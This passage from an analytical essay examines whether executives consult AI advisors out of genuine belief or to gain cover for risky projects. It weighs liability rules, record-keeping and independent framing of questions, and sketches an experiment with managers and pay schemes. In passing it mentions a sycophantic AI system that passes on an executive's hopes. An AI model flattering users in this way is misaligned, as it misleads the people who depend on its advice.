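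These measures would do little to stop a cover-seeker, who would cite a passed accuracy test as further cover and look for another advisor if the first one failed. Changing the personal consequences does work. In the worked comparison, the project stops being worthwhile for the executive once the penalty for failing with the AI's backing exceeds 10 (3 ÷ 0.3). The company doesn't have to raise the penalty to 15, but it does have to make clear beforehand that it won't accept the AI's support as an excuse.

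Personal liability has less effect on executives who genuinely trust an AI advisor than on those who use it as cover. If trusting executives think the chance of failure is 1 percent, a penalty of 15 is an expected loss of only 0.15. Liability might encourage them to check the advice more carefully, but it might also make them reject good advice for fear of blame.

Records matter because they show how the executive obtained the advice. An AI-written memo in favor of a project looks respectable on its own, but much less so beside four earlier conversations in which other AI systems advised against the project. Companies would need to keep every question and answer, including the answers the executive rejected. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a law firm's note on the Krafton case, notes that an executive's direct use of AI tools may not be privileged (protected from disclosure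 in court) if it doesn't involve legal advice from a lawyer. A careful executive seeking cover could still use a private phone or have someone else ask the questions.

Neither set of safeguards works very well for motivated believers, who would read a mediocre accuracy test generously and wouldn't fear liability because they expect to succeed. It would help to have someone with no stake in the project choose the AI advisor and write the question. That person wouldn't pass on the executive's hopes to a sycophantic system, and could ask it for the best cases for and against the project. The same rule would prevent cover-seekers from shopping around, so it may be the most useful one for a company that doesn't know which kind of executive it has.

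### An experiment that could decide the question

To compare the two motives, researchers would have to vary them separately from the advice. They could recruit senior managers and give them past investment proposals whose results are known, as Cole and colleagues did with Indian loan applications. Each manager would privately estimate a proposal's value, consult an AI advisor, give a second private estimate and then decide on the proposal. The researchers would pay managers for accurate estimates.

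One group of managers would earn money only if the projects they approved did well. A second group would earn a bonus for approving projects and pay a penalty when those projects failed, but the penalty would be smaller if the AI had supported the decision. A third group would get the same bonus and pay the full penalty whatever the AI had advised. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much managers wanted the AI's support as an excuse, since nothing else about their pay would differ.

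The researchers would also assign the advice at random. Some of it would be wrong, some would be inconvenient, and some would come with a long, fluent argument instead of a bare recommendation. Halfway through, they would show some managers that the AI was often wrong. For half of those managers, they would also give the same information to the evaluators who set the penalties. Managers who acted from only one motive should behave as follows.

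| | Believer | Cover-seeker | Motivated believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimate after convenient advice | Moves towards the AI's | Hardly moves | Moves towards the AI's |
| Private estimate after unwelcome advice | Moves towards the AI's | Hardly moves | Hardly moves |
| A long argument instead of a bare recommendation | Raises approvals | Makes little difference | Raises approvals if convenient |
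| The manager alone learns that the AI is often wrong | Stops following it | Still follows convenient advice | Follows convenient advice a little less |
| The evaluators learn it too | Stops following it | Stops following it | Follows convenient advice a little less |

Researchers could then easily measure exposure as the share of wrong recommendations that managers followed before and after learning about the errors. If managers who trusted the advisor followed more of them before, and those who used it as cover followed more afterwards, researchers could estimate how long a mistake would have to stay hidden for believers to become the greater danger.

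The pay scheme wouldn't fully determine anyone's motive. Some managers who could gain from an excuse would still believe the advice, and the private estimates are meant to identify them. Finding enough managers would be harder, because reliably detecting a difference between 40 and 50 percent in how often two groups follow bad advice would require nearly 400 managers in each group if everyone made one decision. Researchers could recruit fewer by having each manager judge a series of proposals, which would also show whether trust in the AI grew after a run of good results.

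A penalty in an experiment will never be as serious as losing a career, so the second group might care less about excuses than real executives do. Companies could run part of the test themselves. A bank that introduces an AI advisor could ask its managers for private estimates before and after each consultation and, in some divisions before others, change the rules on who answers for a failed project. If approvals fell in the divisions that changed first while the private estimates there stayed the same, that would mean the managers had been relying on the advisor for protection.
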